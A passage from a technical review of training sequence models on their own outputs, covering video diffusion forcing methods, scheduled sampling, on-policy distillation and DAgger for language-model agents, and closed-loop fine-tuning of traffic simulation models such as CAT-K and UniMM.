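Resampling Forcing had the highest temporal quality of the three in every part of the video. Its temporal quality also fell less over time than Self Forcing's, and it needed no teacher. LongLive had the best-looking frames in the last two parts, but in its video of milk being poured, the milk level rose and then fell during pouring. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, which has access to future frames and can pass on information about them to the student. Resampling Forcing was also trained on 15-second videos, and it used 32 denoising steps per chunk to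 Self Forcing's four, a large difference in speed that the comparison leaves out.

### Artifacts that remain

Wang and colleagues point out that colour shifts and blurring still occur when a model trains on its own rollouts, so the mismatch between training and use is not the only cause of the decline. They suspect that the models also discard useful context. Each denoising step produces an estimate of the finished chunk, rough at first and then more detailed, but existing methods pass on only the last estimate. Trajectory Forcing conditions the early steps of a new chunk on a rough estimate of the previous chunks and the later steps on a refined one. In the setting that worked best, a chunk halfway through denoising is conditioned on the estimate from about two thirds of the way through the previous chunks' denoising.

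The same training procedure scored 84.24 on five-second videos with finished chunks as context and 85.15 with Trajectory Forcing. Adding random noise to the finished chunks lowered the score to 83.87 or 83.95, so damaged context alone does not explain the gain. The test covers one base model, and the gain is less than one point.

The gap was larger on 30-second videos, six times the length used in training. Drift here is the difference in image quality between the first and last five seconds.

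| Method | Overall score | Temporal quality | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 71.06 | 85.35 | 2.21 |
| Trajectory Forcing | 73.98 | 90.39 | 1.38 |
| Rolling Forcing | 71.39 | 82.04 | 0.56 |

Kunhao Liu and colleagues introduced Rolling Forcing in 2025. It denoises a moving window of frames together, with more noise on the later ones, and is trained specially for long videos. It had by far the least drift but the lowest temporal quality. Wang and colleagues attribute this to videos that hardly move. Videos with little motion have few opportunities for errors.

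## Text generation and language-model agents, 2015 to 2026

Resampling Forcing works for video because a frame can be slightly wrong and still lead to the recorded next frame. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a token can't be slightly wrong in this way because it either matches the recorded text or differs from it.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a compromise between teacher forcing and training on the model's own text. At each step, the model's next input is the recorded token with probability $\beta$ and a token the model has just produced with probability $1-\beta$. The target is always the recorded next token. If the recorded caption is "a dog runs on the beach" and the model writes "cat" after "a", it trains on predicting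 "runs" after "a cat". The probability $\beta$ starts near 1, because an untrained model's tokens are close to random, and falls during training.

The pair of "a cat" and "runs" is a closed-loop sample like those DaD uses, but DaD and scheduled sampling handle such samples differently. DaD stores samples from whole rollouts alongside the recorded pairs. Scheduled sampling mixes true and generated tokens within one sequence, makes new samples for every update and stores none of them. DaD's models also predict a single next state, whereas a language model can draw its next token at random.

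The main test was image captioning, with 75,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for evaluation. Two scores measured how much each generated caption overlapped with captions people wrote.

| Inputs during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| True previous word | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Scheduled sampling with random words instead of the model's own | 29.2 | 90.9 |
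| Always the model's own words | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Random input words gave about a fifth of the gain on BLEU-4 and half of it on CIDEr, so part of the benefit came from noise rather than from the model's own mistakes. The last row shows why $\beta$ has to start high. Flipping the coin once per caption instead of once per word did as badly. An entry that used scheduled sampling came first in the 2015 captioning challenge, but these results are for small recurrent networks and now matter mainly as history.

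### When the recorded word no longer fits

Later the same year, Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling aims at the wrong target. Consider sequences of two tokens. Let $P_1$ be the true distribution of the first token, $P_2$ that of the second token on its own, and $P_{2|z}$ that of the second token after a first token $z$. Let $Q$ stand for the model's distributions. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

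$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|Q_1)+\beta\,E_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_{2|z}\|Q_{2|z})+(1-\beta)\,E_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|Q_{2|z}).$$

The last term is a problem because, when the model draws its own first token, the recorded second token was written to follow a different one. On average the target is therefore $P_2$, which does not depend on the first token.

Suppose the training text consists of "New York" and "San Francisco", equally often. When the model draws "San" as its first word, the training example is "New York" half the time, which makes "York" the target after "San". If training feeds the model the true previous word with probability $\beta$ and its own word otherwise, the best model writes a mismatched second word with probability $(1-\beta)/2$. At $\beta=0.5$, a quarter of its output is "San York" or "New Francisco". At $\beta=0$ the share is half, because the best model learns only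 how common each word is in each position, regardless of the previous word. Teacher forcing, with $\beta=1$, makes no such mistakes here.

Scheduled sampling is not consistent, meaning that it can fail to recover the true distribution even with enough data and a flexible enough model. It fails for the same reason as in Talvitie's coin example, because the recording and the model make separate random choices. It should do less harm when each input has few plausible outputs. In parsing, where most sentences have a single correct tree, Bengio and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1. Huszár guessed that it helped with captions because training stopped before reaching the bad optimum.

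Huszár also gave a different explanation for the poor quality of generated text. Teacher forcing minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the data but barely penalises it for producing text that nobody would write. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, penalises implausible output. Computing it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes, which a dataset of sentences does not provide. On-policy distillation later used a second, stronger language model to approximate this probability.

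### The dispute over exposure bias

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) doubted the assumption behind all of this work, that drift is a serious problem for text. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles with teacher forcing and had it continue prompts that were either real text or text it had written itself. If drift mattered, the continuations of real text should have been clearly better, and the gap should have widened with longer prompts.

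Neither happened. The ratio between the two BLEU scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for given texts of 20 to 60 tokens. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the given text, the ratio rose to between 1.06 and 1.10, which showed that the measure could detect damage. The model still wrote fairly good sentences after a shuffled text, an ability they called self-recovery.

BLEU measures the quality of a continuation but not whether it fits what came before. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) instead measured how errors accumulate, using the bounds for behaviour cloning. If the average error per token on recorded text is $\varepsilon$, the total over $T$ tokens of the model's own text should lie between $T\varepsilon$ (no compounding) and $T^2\varepsilon$ (the worst case). They tested the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned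 on Wikipedia as the expert, and defined error as the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. Over completions of up to 512 tokens, the total error grew nearly quadratically with length.

The excess over $T\varepsilon$ was 39% when the model sampled its words, 61% when it always took the most likely word and 70% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts. The worst case for 512 tokens would be an excess of about 51,000%, so errors did compound, but GPT-2 stayed very near the lower limit. The excess also grew roughly in proportion to length, so 39% at 512 tokens would mean about 5% at 60 tokens. That is not far from what He and colleagues found, also with sampling, so the two papers disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements.

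A stronger claim is that long outputs are bound to fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces it to Yann LeCun's 2023 argument that if each token is wrong with probability $e$, a text of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$. For $e=0.1\%$, that is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a wrong token can't be corrected later. But a transformer has access to everything it has written, so it can correct an earlier error.

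How often models do this depends on the error:

- Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that small transformers could repair corrupted inputs although they had trained only on clean sequences.
- *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in a chain of reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of continuations.
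- In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four older open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own, as *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) points out. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from natural failures. It cut wrong solutions by the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and had the model complete each partial solution 16 times. In the examples it shows, the model often reached the right answer from early cuts, but at later cuts the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low, so recovery depended on how far the mistake had already shaped the text.

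Drift is easier to find in other kinds of sequence. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable drop in quality when a model works from its own audio tokens instead of the true ones. The model predicts several tokens at once, which makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. However, *S²LMR* (2026), about a system that looks up passages one after another in a long document, found that teacher forcing held up better than training on the model's own predictions as documents grew longer, because the predicted earlier passages made noisy training inputs.

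### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. It usually relies on a fixed set of texts. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated the teacher as an expert that one can query, and cited DAgger as their model. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation, repeats four steps:

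1. With probability $\lambda$, have the student write answers to a batch of prompts. Otherwise take answers from a fixed dataset.
2. Have the teacher compute, at every position in each answer, its probabilities for the next token given the text so far.
3. Adjust the student so that its own probabilities move closer to the teacher's, treating the text as fixed.
4. Discard the batch and start again with the updated student.

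With $\lambda=1$, the student generates all the text, and the method is on-policy distillation. This addresses Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling because the label fits the state the student has reached. When the student writes "San", the target is what the teacher would write after "San".

The first experiments used models that are small by current standards, with a teacher of 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, the improvement over the untrained student was 2.1 times that of older distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school arithmetic. In summarisation, on-policy training on 5% of the documents, without any human-written summaries, outperformed ordinary distillation on all the documents. The student has to be competent at the start, because it learns little from the teacher's feedback on gibberish,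 so Agarwal and colleagues first trained every student in the ordinary way.

By 2026 on-policy distillation was common enough that *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covered versions with several teachers, with a model teaching itself, and for agents.

### What on-policy distillation takes from DAgger

The states still come from the learner and the labels from an expert, but the loss and the treatment of old data differ.

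| Method | Input comes from | Target | Loss | Keeps earlier batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Learner, with some help from the expert | Expert's action | Any supervised loss | Yes |
| Scheduled sampling | Recording, with more and more of the model's own tokens | Recorded next token | Log loss | No |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's probabilities for the next token | Often reverse KL | No |

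Without aggregation, the student can forget corrections it received early in training. Aggregation also made each DAgger update a Follow-The-Leader step. AggreVaTeD had already dropped aggregation in 2017 to save computation.

The choice of divergence matters when the student is too weak to match the teacher. Suppose the teacher assigns 49.5% probability to each of two good next words and 1% to a bad word. One student might spread its probability evenly over the three words, while another might put 98% on one good word and 1% on each of the others.

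| Student | Forward KL, $\sum P_T\ln(P_T/P_S)$ | Reverse KL, $\sum P_S\ln(P_S/P_T)$ |
|---|---|---|
| One third on each word | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98% on one good word | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that writes both good words but also writes the bad one a third of the time, and reverse KL is lower for the student that nearly always writes the same good word. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task. Reverse KL was much better for following general instructions, while forward KL did well on arithmetic.

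The teacher also labels each token given the student's half-finished sentence, so it can correct the next token but cannot replace the whole sentence with a better one. This limit matters little in ordinary text, but it becomes important when the sentence is a command that changes something.

### DAgger for software agents

In each turn, a language-model agent writes some reasoning and a command, and the computer runs the command and returns the result. The state is the history of all turns so far. If the agent edits the wrong file, later turns start from a damaged project until the agent undoes the edit.

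Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained agents to repair software with a method much closer to the original DAgger. Each training run goes as follows:

1. At every turn, the teacher reads the history and writes the turn it would take. This becomes the label.
2. With probability $\beta_i$, the computer executes the teacher's turn. Otherwise it executes a turn that the student writes.
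3. The run continues until the agent submits its repair or reaches 100 turns.
4. The student trains on all the teacher's turns with ordinary cross-entropy, including the turns at which its own command was executed.

Because the label is text, the method needs only the teacher's output, so it would also work with a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available. The loop ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each. As in on-policy distillation, there was no aggregation, and each batch was used only in its own round.

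The teacher's share $\beta_i$ was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. The student therefore never controlled more than 40% of the turns, and long stretches without the teacher's help were very rare. Ross and colleagues' theorem requires the teacher's average share to go to zero, so it gives no guarantee here. Li and colleagues also dropped runs that ended without a valid repair, which removed some of the worst drift from the training data.

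The students were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, of which 466 ran in the researchers' setup. An agent solves a problem if its repair passes the project's tests.

| Training | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 4B, 100 held-out training-type tasks | 8B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, 100 held-out training-type tasks |
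|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 5% | 7.7% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8% | 8.2% | 4% |
| Behaviour cloning on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 15% | 23.4% | 12% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% | 16% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 16% | 27.3% | 17% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 17% | 29.8% | 19% |

On SWE-bench Verified, DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, or about 18 and 17 problems. A score near 28% on 466 problems has a sampling error of about two points, and the table gives one score per method without a range. Similar gains for both students are more convincing than either gain alone. The variant in which the student starts and the teacher finishes takes its handover from AggreVaTe but doesn't measure cost-to-go.

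To check whether the method also reduced distribution shift, Li and colleagues let each 4B student work alone on 100 tasks and measured its reverse KL from the teacher. With behaviour cloning, the reverse KL fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then gradually rose to 0.126 with further training, as one would expect if the student was fitting the teacher's states ever more closely. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. On-policy distillation improved more slowly because a weak student's early runs mostly fail, so the teacher ends up labelling states from which the student has little chance of recovering.

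The breakdown of failures by cause is less informative because, after training, only about 2% of runs ended without a submission, roughly ten for DAgger and seven for on-policy distillation. The percentages for causes such as repeating the same command are therefore based on a handful of cases.

These gains are for small models that still perform well below the frontier. In *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the 30-billion-parameter teacher itself solves 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while a newer 27-billion-parameter model they tested solves 67.2%.

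### Later tests

Hou and colleagues used the same 8B student, teacher and benchmark, but did not run Li and colleagues' method. Their student reached 17.6% with behaviour cloning and 18.7% with on-policy distillation on all turns, compared with 23.4% and 26.2% for Li and colleagues. The two papers differed in training length and limits on history size. Such choices moved the baselines by six to eight points, about twice the gain from DAgger, so only comparisons within one paper are informative.

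*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) is the closest independent test of the idea. In on-policy distillation, the student writes both the history and the turn it trains on. The paper varied these separately, with either the student or the teacher writing each. The teacher was the student's starting model with written hints about how to solve the task, and it supplied the target probabilities in all four combinations. The table gives the success rates of Qwen3-14B on four kinds of agent task.

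| History | Current turn | Resembles | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | No training | 19.8% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| Teacher | Teacher | Behaviour cloning | 84.9% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| Student | Teacher | DAgger | 85.2% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| Teacher | Student | Prefix replay | 84.3% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Student | Student | On-policy distillation | 79.1% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 67.9% |

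Across three models and four tasks, the DAgger-like combination had the highest success rate in 10 of 12 cases, and full on-policy distillation had the lowest in all 12. Nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model came from having a teacher. Switching from the teacher's history to the student's changed the success rate by −0.6 to +3.9 points, about the same size as the gain Li and colleagues report.

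Gao and colleagues traced the weakness of on-policy distillation to the half-finished commands. They took histories that contained an uncorrected error and had the teacher either write a whole new turn or continue one that the student had begun. For the 8B model, 80.2% of turns were appropriate when the teacher wrote the whole turn, compared with 56.2% when it had to keep the student's reasoning and half of its command. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a test of tool use over several turns, where having the teacher write one corrective turn gave 24.9% accuracy, compared with 19.0% for plain on-policy distillation.

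In that paper, letting the teacher finish the task and keeping only successful runs gave 16.5%, the worst of the three. Only 37.2% of the teacher's completions passed, so the filter removed the hard situations that the student most needed to learn to recover from. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) had earlier used the same handover and filter for software agents, where they worked best alongside ordinary teacher demonstrations.

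Gao and colleagues also found that mixing helped. For Qwen3-14B, an equal blend of all four combinations beat the DAgger-like one by 0.5 to 3.3 points, even though the blend included the combination that performed worst on its own. The best schedule put most of the teacher-written data early and most of the student-written data late, much like a decreasing $\beta$.

### When the teacher is out of its depth

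DAgger's theory assumes that the expert's answer is correct in every state, but a student's muddled history may be unlike any text the teacher model was trained on. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) calls this reversed exposure bias. It found that the teacher's predictions on student-written reasoning moved further from its predictions on its own reasoning as the text grew longer. Hou and colleagues saw a local version of this in software tasks, just after the teacher took over from the student. The teacher assigned low confidence to 35.1% of the student's sampled answers in the first three turns, compared with 26.2% over all the turns after the handover.

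Several methods of 2026 let the teacher act for part of the run so that the histories remain the kind the teacher can handle. This causes a problem for reverse KL, which is an average over tokens that the student would write, because the teacher's tokens come from a different distribution. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by weighting each of the teacher's tokens by the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. A token that the student would write 10% of the time and the teacher 50% gets a weight of one fifth. Li and colleagues' method doesn't need this correction, since it always trains on the teacher's tokens.

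Hou and colleagues instead left out the turns and answers that seemed least useful. They began with prefix replay, which stores finished runs. The current student writes one new turn from some point in a stored run, and the teacher scores it. Prefix replay doesn't execute the new turn, so training doesn't have to wait for the computer.

Using only stored runs by the teacher, the method raised a newer 9-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 53.7%, while on-policy distillation with fresh runs reached 57.7%. Hou and colleagues then had the student, before training, begin a tenth of the stored runs, which raised the score to 55.1%. Dropping the answers on which the teacher was least confident raised it further, to 57.1%. Confidence filtering alone, without the runs begun by the student, gave 54.5%.

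Choosing the right turns mattered as much. After each run, the teacher reviewed the whole record and picked the 40% of its own turns that had proved important, such as a correct diagnosis. On the teacher's runs alone, this gave 57.3%, while a random 40% gave 53.7%. All the changes together gave 59.5%. Training took 3.0 hours and 171,000 commands, compared with 5.5 hours and 308,000 commands for on-policy distillation that collects new runs while it trains. The stored histories come from the student before training, so they match its mistakes less and less as it improves, and refreshing them would require more runs.

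## Traffic simulation and driving, 2018 to 2026

A car's position, unlike a word, can be slightly wrong, so a recording of real traffic can provide a useful correction when a model has drifted by half a metre. The recording stops being useful once the simulated car makes a different manoeuvre from the recorded one. Suppose a recorded car turned left at a junction at 36 km/h, but in the model's rollout it goes straight on at the same speed. Two seconds after the paths divide, the next recorded position, half a second ahead, is about 32 metres from the simulated car. DaD would use that position as the target, and the car would have to travel at about 230 km/h to reach it in time.

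As with Talvitie's coin, the rollout contains no mistake, since real drivers go both ways at that junction. Researchers call behaviour with several plausible futures multimodal. Multimodality matters most in traffic simulation, where a model moves the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a self-driving car that engineers want to test. The simulation is realistic only if its cars turn left about as often as real ones do. DAgger would need an expert to say what the car that went straight should do next. Researchers can't ask the road users in recorded traffic, and a single scene in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of such recordings, has up to 128 of them.

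### Displaced paths and hidden codes

ChauffeurNet, a driving model that Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale presented in 2018, trained on synthetic states, as Pomerleau's ALVINN had. Its developers perturbed a car's recorded path and designed a recovery path for it. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024), Zhang, Karkus and colleagues accept that this reduces distribution shift but doubt that it suits traffic simulation, because recoveries for pedestrians and cyclists are hard to design and designed recoveries may not look like real behaviour. In *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), Yadav, Bohn and Meisen add that a real car may be physically unable to reach some of the perturbed states.

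TrafficSim (Simon Suo and colleagues, 2021) took its drifted states from the model's own rollouts instead. It is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates a movement from a hidden code, so that different codes can produce different manoeuvres. In training, a second network with access to the recorded future supplies the code, which in simulation has to come from the past alone. According to *UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), using the recorded future kept the training rollouts close to the recording. If the recorded car turned left, the code should produce a left turn, and the recording remains a valid target for the rest of the rollout.

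### The likeliest move nearest the log

Closest Among Top-K (CAT-K), which Zhang and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, uses the recording to guide the rollout without a second network. It fine-tunes models such as SMART, which generate traffic much as a language model generates text. SMART has a vocabulary of 2,048 movements, each lasting half a second. At every step it assigns each movement a probability for each road user, and the simulation samples one according to those probabilities.

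For one road user, let $s_t$ be the recorded position and heading at step $t$, and $\hat s_t$ the same in the rollout. Let $f(\hat s_t,x_c)$ be the state after movement $x_c$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two states, as the average distance between the four corners of the vehicle in one and in the other. Write $\mathcal K_t$ for the set of the $K$ movements that the model considers likeliest at step $t$. The rollout takes the one that ends nearest the recording:

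$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\in\mathcal K_t} d\big(f(\hat s_t,x_c),\,s_{t+1}\big),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=f(\hat s_t,x_{c_t}).$$

The training target is the movement that ends nearest the recording out of the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$c^*_t=\arg\min_{c\in V} d\big(f(\hat s_t,x_c),\,s_{t+1}\big).$$

Training then minimises the average of $-\log\pi(c^*_t\mid \hat s_{0:t})$ over all road users and steps, to make the targets likely in the rollout states.

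Suppose the recorded car makes a sharp left turn, and the model's likeliest movements are going straight at various speeds and two gentle left turns. The rollout takes the tighter of the gentle turns and ends up slightly wide of the recorded path. The target at that step is the sharp turn, to which the model gave too low a probability. The target at the next step is a movement that cuts back towards the recorded path. DaD uses the same target, but here the rollout never goes straight on when the recorded car turned, provided that at least one left turn is among the $K$ likeliest movements.

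With $K=1$ the rollout always takes the model's most probable movement. With $K=|V|$ it follows the recording as closely as the vocabulary allows, which Zhang and colleagues treat as ordinary behaviour cloning. An 8-second rollout has 16 steps, so $K=32$ gives $32^{16}$, or about $10^{24}$, possible sequences of likely movements. Choosing the nearest movement at each step is an approximation that avoids searching for the best sequence. The model must already be fairly good for the recorded manoeuvre to be among its likely ones, and Zhang and colleagues trained it by behaviour cloning for 32 passes through the data before 10 passes of CAT-K.

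### What CAT-K added in 2024

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores traffic models on realism. A model gets one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for everyone in the scene. The score measures how well the simulated speeds, distances, collisions and departures from the road match the recorded ones. These were the results on the 2024 version of the test:

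| Model | Parameters | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| SMART-tiny, cloned, as published | 7 million | 0.7591 |
| SMART-large, cloned | 102 million | 0.7614 |
| SMART-tiny, cloned, retuned by Zhang and colleagues | 7 million | 0.7671 |
| SMART-tiny, fine-tuned with CAT-K | 7 million | 0.7702 |

The CAT-K model ranked first on the leaderboard when it was submitted. It beat the published version of the same small model by 0.0111, of which 0.0080 came from better-tuned behavior cloning and 0.0031 from closed-loop fine-tuning. The 0.0031 gain is still larger than what the published models gained from having 14 times as many parameters.

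Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one behavior-cloned model in several ways and tested each version on 880 validation scenes. In the methods where the rollout follows the model's own predictions, the training target is always the movement that leads back to the recorded trajectory.

| Further training | Realism |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More cloning | 0.7590 |
| Random noise around the recorded path | 0.7562 |
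| Rollouts that draw from the five likeliest movements | 0.6478 |
| The same, with badly drifted rollouts removed | 0.6860 |
| Rollouts that always take the likeliest movement | 0.6361 |
| CAT-5 | 0.7423 |
| CAT-32 | 0.7616 |
| CAT-64 | 0.7602 |

Training on plain rollouts from the five most likely movements lowered realism by 0.110, about 30 times as much as CAT-32 raised it. Removing the drifted rollouts recovered only part of the loss. Even CAT-5 left the model worse than before, so the recording needs to influence the rollout strongly. CAT-32 scored only 0.0026 higher than more cloning, and each figure comes from a single training run. A method that reverses the order, taking the five movements nearest the recording and drawing one according to the model's probabilities, scored 0.7596, nearly as high as CAT-32.

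A separate test, in which the model controls a single car, supports the view that multimodality caused the damage. In this test the model has to drive well but doesn't have to reproduce the whole range of human behaviour. With cloning, it collided in 5.68% of scenes and drove off the road in 0.53%. Fine-tuning on rollouts of the most likely movement lowered collisions to 4.33%, close to the 4.22% with CAT-3. But it raised the off-road rate to 1.38%, whereas CAT-3 lowered it to 0.35%.

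### Tokenisation as a source of drift

Like SMART, most of the leading models on the 2024 test used vocabularies of movements. Mixture models, which predict a handful of possible paths in continuous coordinates and a probability for each, had scored lower. Lin and colleagues suspected that the training data explained more of the gap than the usual explanation, that a few paths cannot represent the variety of traffic.

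They began by writing both families in one form. If $x$ is the scene so far and $y$ a road user's future path, then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} q(k\mid x)\,m_k(y\mid x),$$

where $q(k\mid x)$ is the probability of candidate $k$ and $m_k$ is the distribution of paths for that candidate. A vocabulary of movements is a mixture with a large number of fixed candidates, or anchors, and no further adjustment to their paths.

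Lin and colleagues argue that a model with a vocabulary already trains on closed-loop samples, because converting a recording into vocabulary items creates them. Suppose the vocabulary contains only movements of 5 and 6 metres, and a recorded car covers 5.4 metres per step. The nearest item for the first step is 5 metres, which leaves the tokenised car 0.4 metres behind. After the second step the recorded car is at 10.8 metres, so the nearest item is 6 metres, although 5 metres is closer to the 5.4 metres that the car covered. The training data thus pair a car that is 0.4 metres behind with a movement that lets it catch up. This pair has the form of a DaD sample, but the drift comes from rounding.

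Mixture models that predict continuous paths don't need rounding, so earlier ones trained on exact recorded positions. To give such models closed-loop samples, Lin and colleagues roll a model forward in half-second steps. At each step, the program picks the candidate path nearest the recording, moves the road user along it and uses the resulting states as input, with the recorded future still as the target. If the nearest candidate is too far from the recording, the program keeps the recorded states instead.

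They then trained models with 2,048 anchors on recorded inputs and on closed-loop samples, and tested them on 150 validation scenes:

| Model | Recorded inputs | Closed-loop samples |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors only, like a vocabulary | 0.6666 | 0.7591 |
| Anchors with a continuous adjustment | 0.7361 | 0.7674 |

The vocabulary model's score fell by 0.09 without closed-loop samples, which may be because it trained on exact positions but has to simulate from rounded ones. The adjustment reduces rounding errors, so a model that uses it loses less without the samples.

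A faster version of the method moves road users along the anchors themselves, without running the network. It cut training time from about 43 hours to 11, close to the 10 hours for recorded inputs, and scored 0.7674, compared with 0.7658 for the original method. So most of the benefit comes from pairing inputs slightly off the recorded path with targets that lead back to it, rather than from using the movements the network rates as likely. Unlike random noise, the rounding errors are also ones the finished model makes. CAT-K may have gained so little over cloning because SMART had already trained on rounding errors, so CAT-K added only the errors that come from the model's own predictions.

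### When the recorded future leaks into the input

A mixture model usually predicts several seconds ahead, although the simulation uses only the first half second before the model predicts again. Longer predictions helped up to a point. With recorded inputs, the 2,048-anchor model scored 0.7361 when it predicted half a second ahead, 0.7570 at four seconds and 0.7489 at eight. But closed-loop samples at first made the four-second models worse, which Lin and colleagues traced to two problems.

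The first is that the model's input can leak the recorded future. The model has to predict the four seconds after time $t$, and the program builds the last half second of its input by picking the candidate nearest the recording. If it compares candidates with the recording over four seconds, that choice depends on the recorded path up to 3.5 seconds after $t$, which is most of what the model has to predict. If the recorded car is about to turn left, for example, the best four-second match is a left turn, and its first half second veers slightly left. The model can then learn to predict left turns from that veer, without attending to the other cars. In simulation there is no recorded future, so the input lacks this hint. Lin and colleagues call this shortcut learning. It occurs whenever the matching window is longer than the interval between predictions, and setting the window to half a second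 removes it.

The half-second window causes the other problem, because the loss still picks the candidate it rewards by comparing four-second paths. Imagine two candidates:

| Candidate | Distance from the recording after 0.5 s | Distance after 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 3 m |
| B | 40 cm | 1 m |

The program that builds the training inputs moves the car along candidate A, but the loss makes candidate B more likely. In simulation, the model therefore chooses B and reaches states 40 cm off the path that were absent from its training inputs. Lin and colleagues compare this to off-policy learning, in which the policy that collects the data differs from the one being trained. The remedy is to pick the rewarded candidate over half a second too, while still training its whole path on four seconds of the recording.

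They tested these choices on two kinds of model that predict four seconds ahead. One has 2,048 anchors with a continuous adjustment. The other has six candidates with no anchors, so each path can take any shape.

| Inputs | Window for building inputs | Window for the rewarded candidate | Six free candidates | 2,048 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | – | 4 s | 0.7409 | 0.7570 |
| Closed-loop | 4 s | 4 s | 0.7376 | 0.7475 |
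| Closed-loop | 0.5 s | 4 s | 0.7624 | 0.7504 |
| Closed-loop | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.7583 | 0.7666 |

With the leak, both models did worse than with recorded inputs. Their speeds and accelerations became more realistic and their interactions with other road users less realistic, which is consistent with relying on the leak. Closing the leak was enough for the model with six free candidates. Aligning the windows then lowered its score slightly, and Lin and colleagues left its second window at four seconds. The anchor model needed both changes. It depends more on picking the right candidate, whereas a free candidate can adjust its path. The smallest differences in the table may be noise, since the test had only 150 scenes.

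On the full test set, the best version scored 0.7684 with 4 million parameters, slightly below CAT-K's 0.7702. The version with six free candidates scored 0.7628, higher than the 102-million-parameter SMART, so using few candidates did not lower the score much. More realistic traffic also changes driving test results. When Lin and colleagues replaced a driving simulator's standard rule-based traffic with their model, the share of 100 scenes in which a rule-based driver collided rose from 3% to 6%.

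### From traffic models to cameras

CAT-K requires a list of movements and a formula for where each one leads, and an end-to-end driving model has neither. It turns camera images into a path several seconds long, a separate controller follows the path with some delay and error, and the simulator has to render new images at every step. In *RoaD*, Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025) adapted CAT-K to such models. Their policy samples 64 paths at each step and drives the one nearest the recording over the next two seconds. If that path is more than 3 metres away, the program blends it into the recorded path over three seconds. The policy then trains on the path the car followed, so no one has to compute a recovery.

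Yadav and colleagues used the recording to guide the rollout only at its first step. Their model predicts several candidate six-second paths for one car and a probability for each. In training, the program picks the path nearest the recording, drives two seconds of it, and has the model predict again from where the car ended up. After that, the car follows the same candidate, however far it strays from the recording. The table compares the methods that have no expert and rely on the recording for guidance.

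| Method | What moves the rollout | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| DaD | The model's only prediction | Recorded next state |
| CAT-K | The nearest to the recording of the $K$ likeliest movements | The movement that ends nearest the recording |
| UniMM | The candidate nearest the recording | Recorded future path |
| RoaD | The nearest of 64 sampled paths, with blending if it is too far off | The path the car followed |
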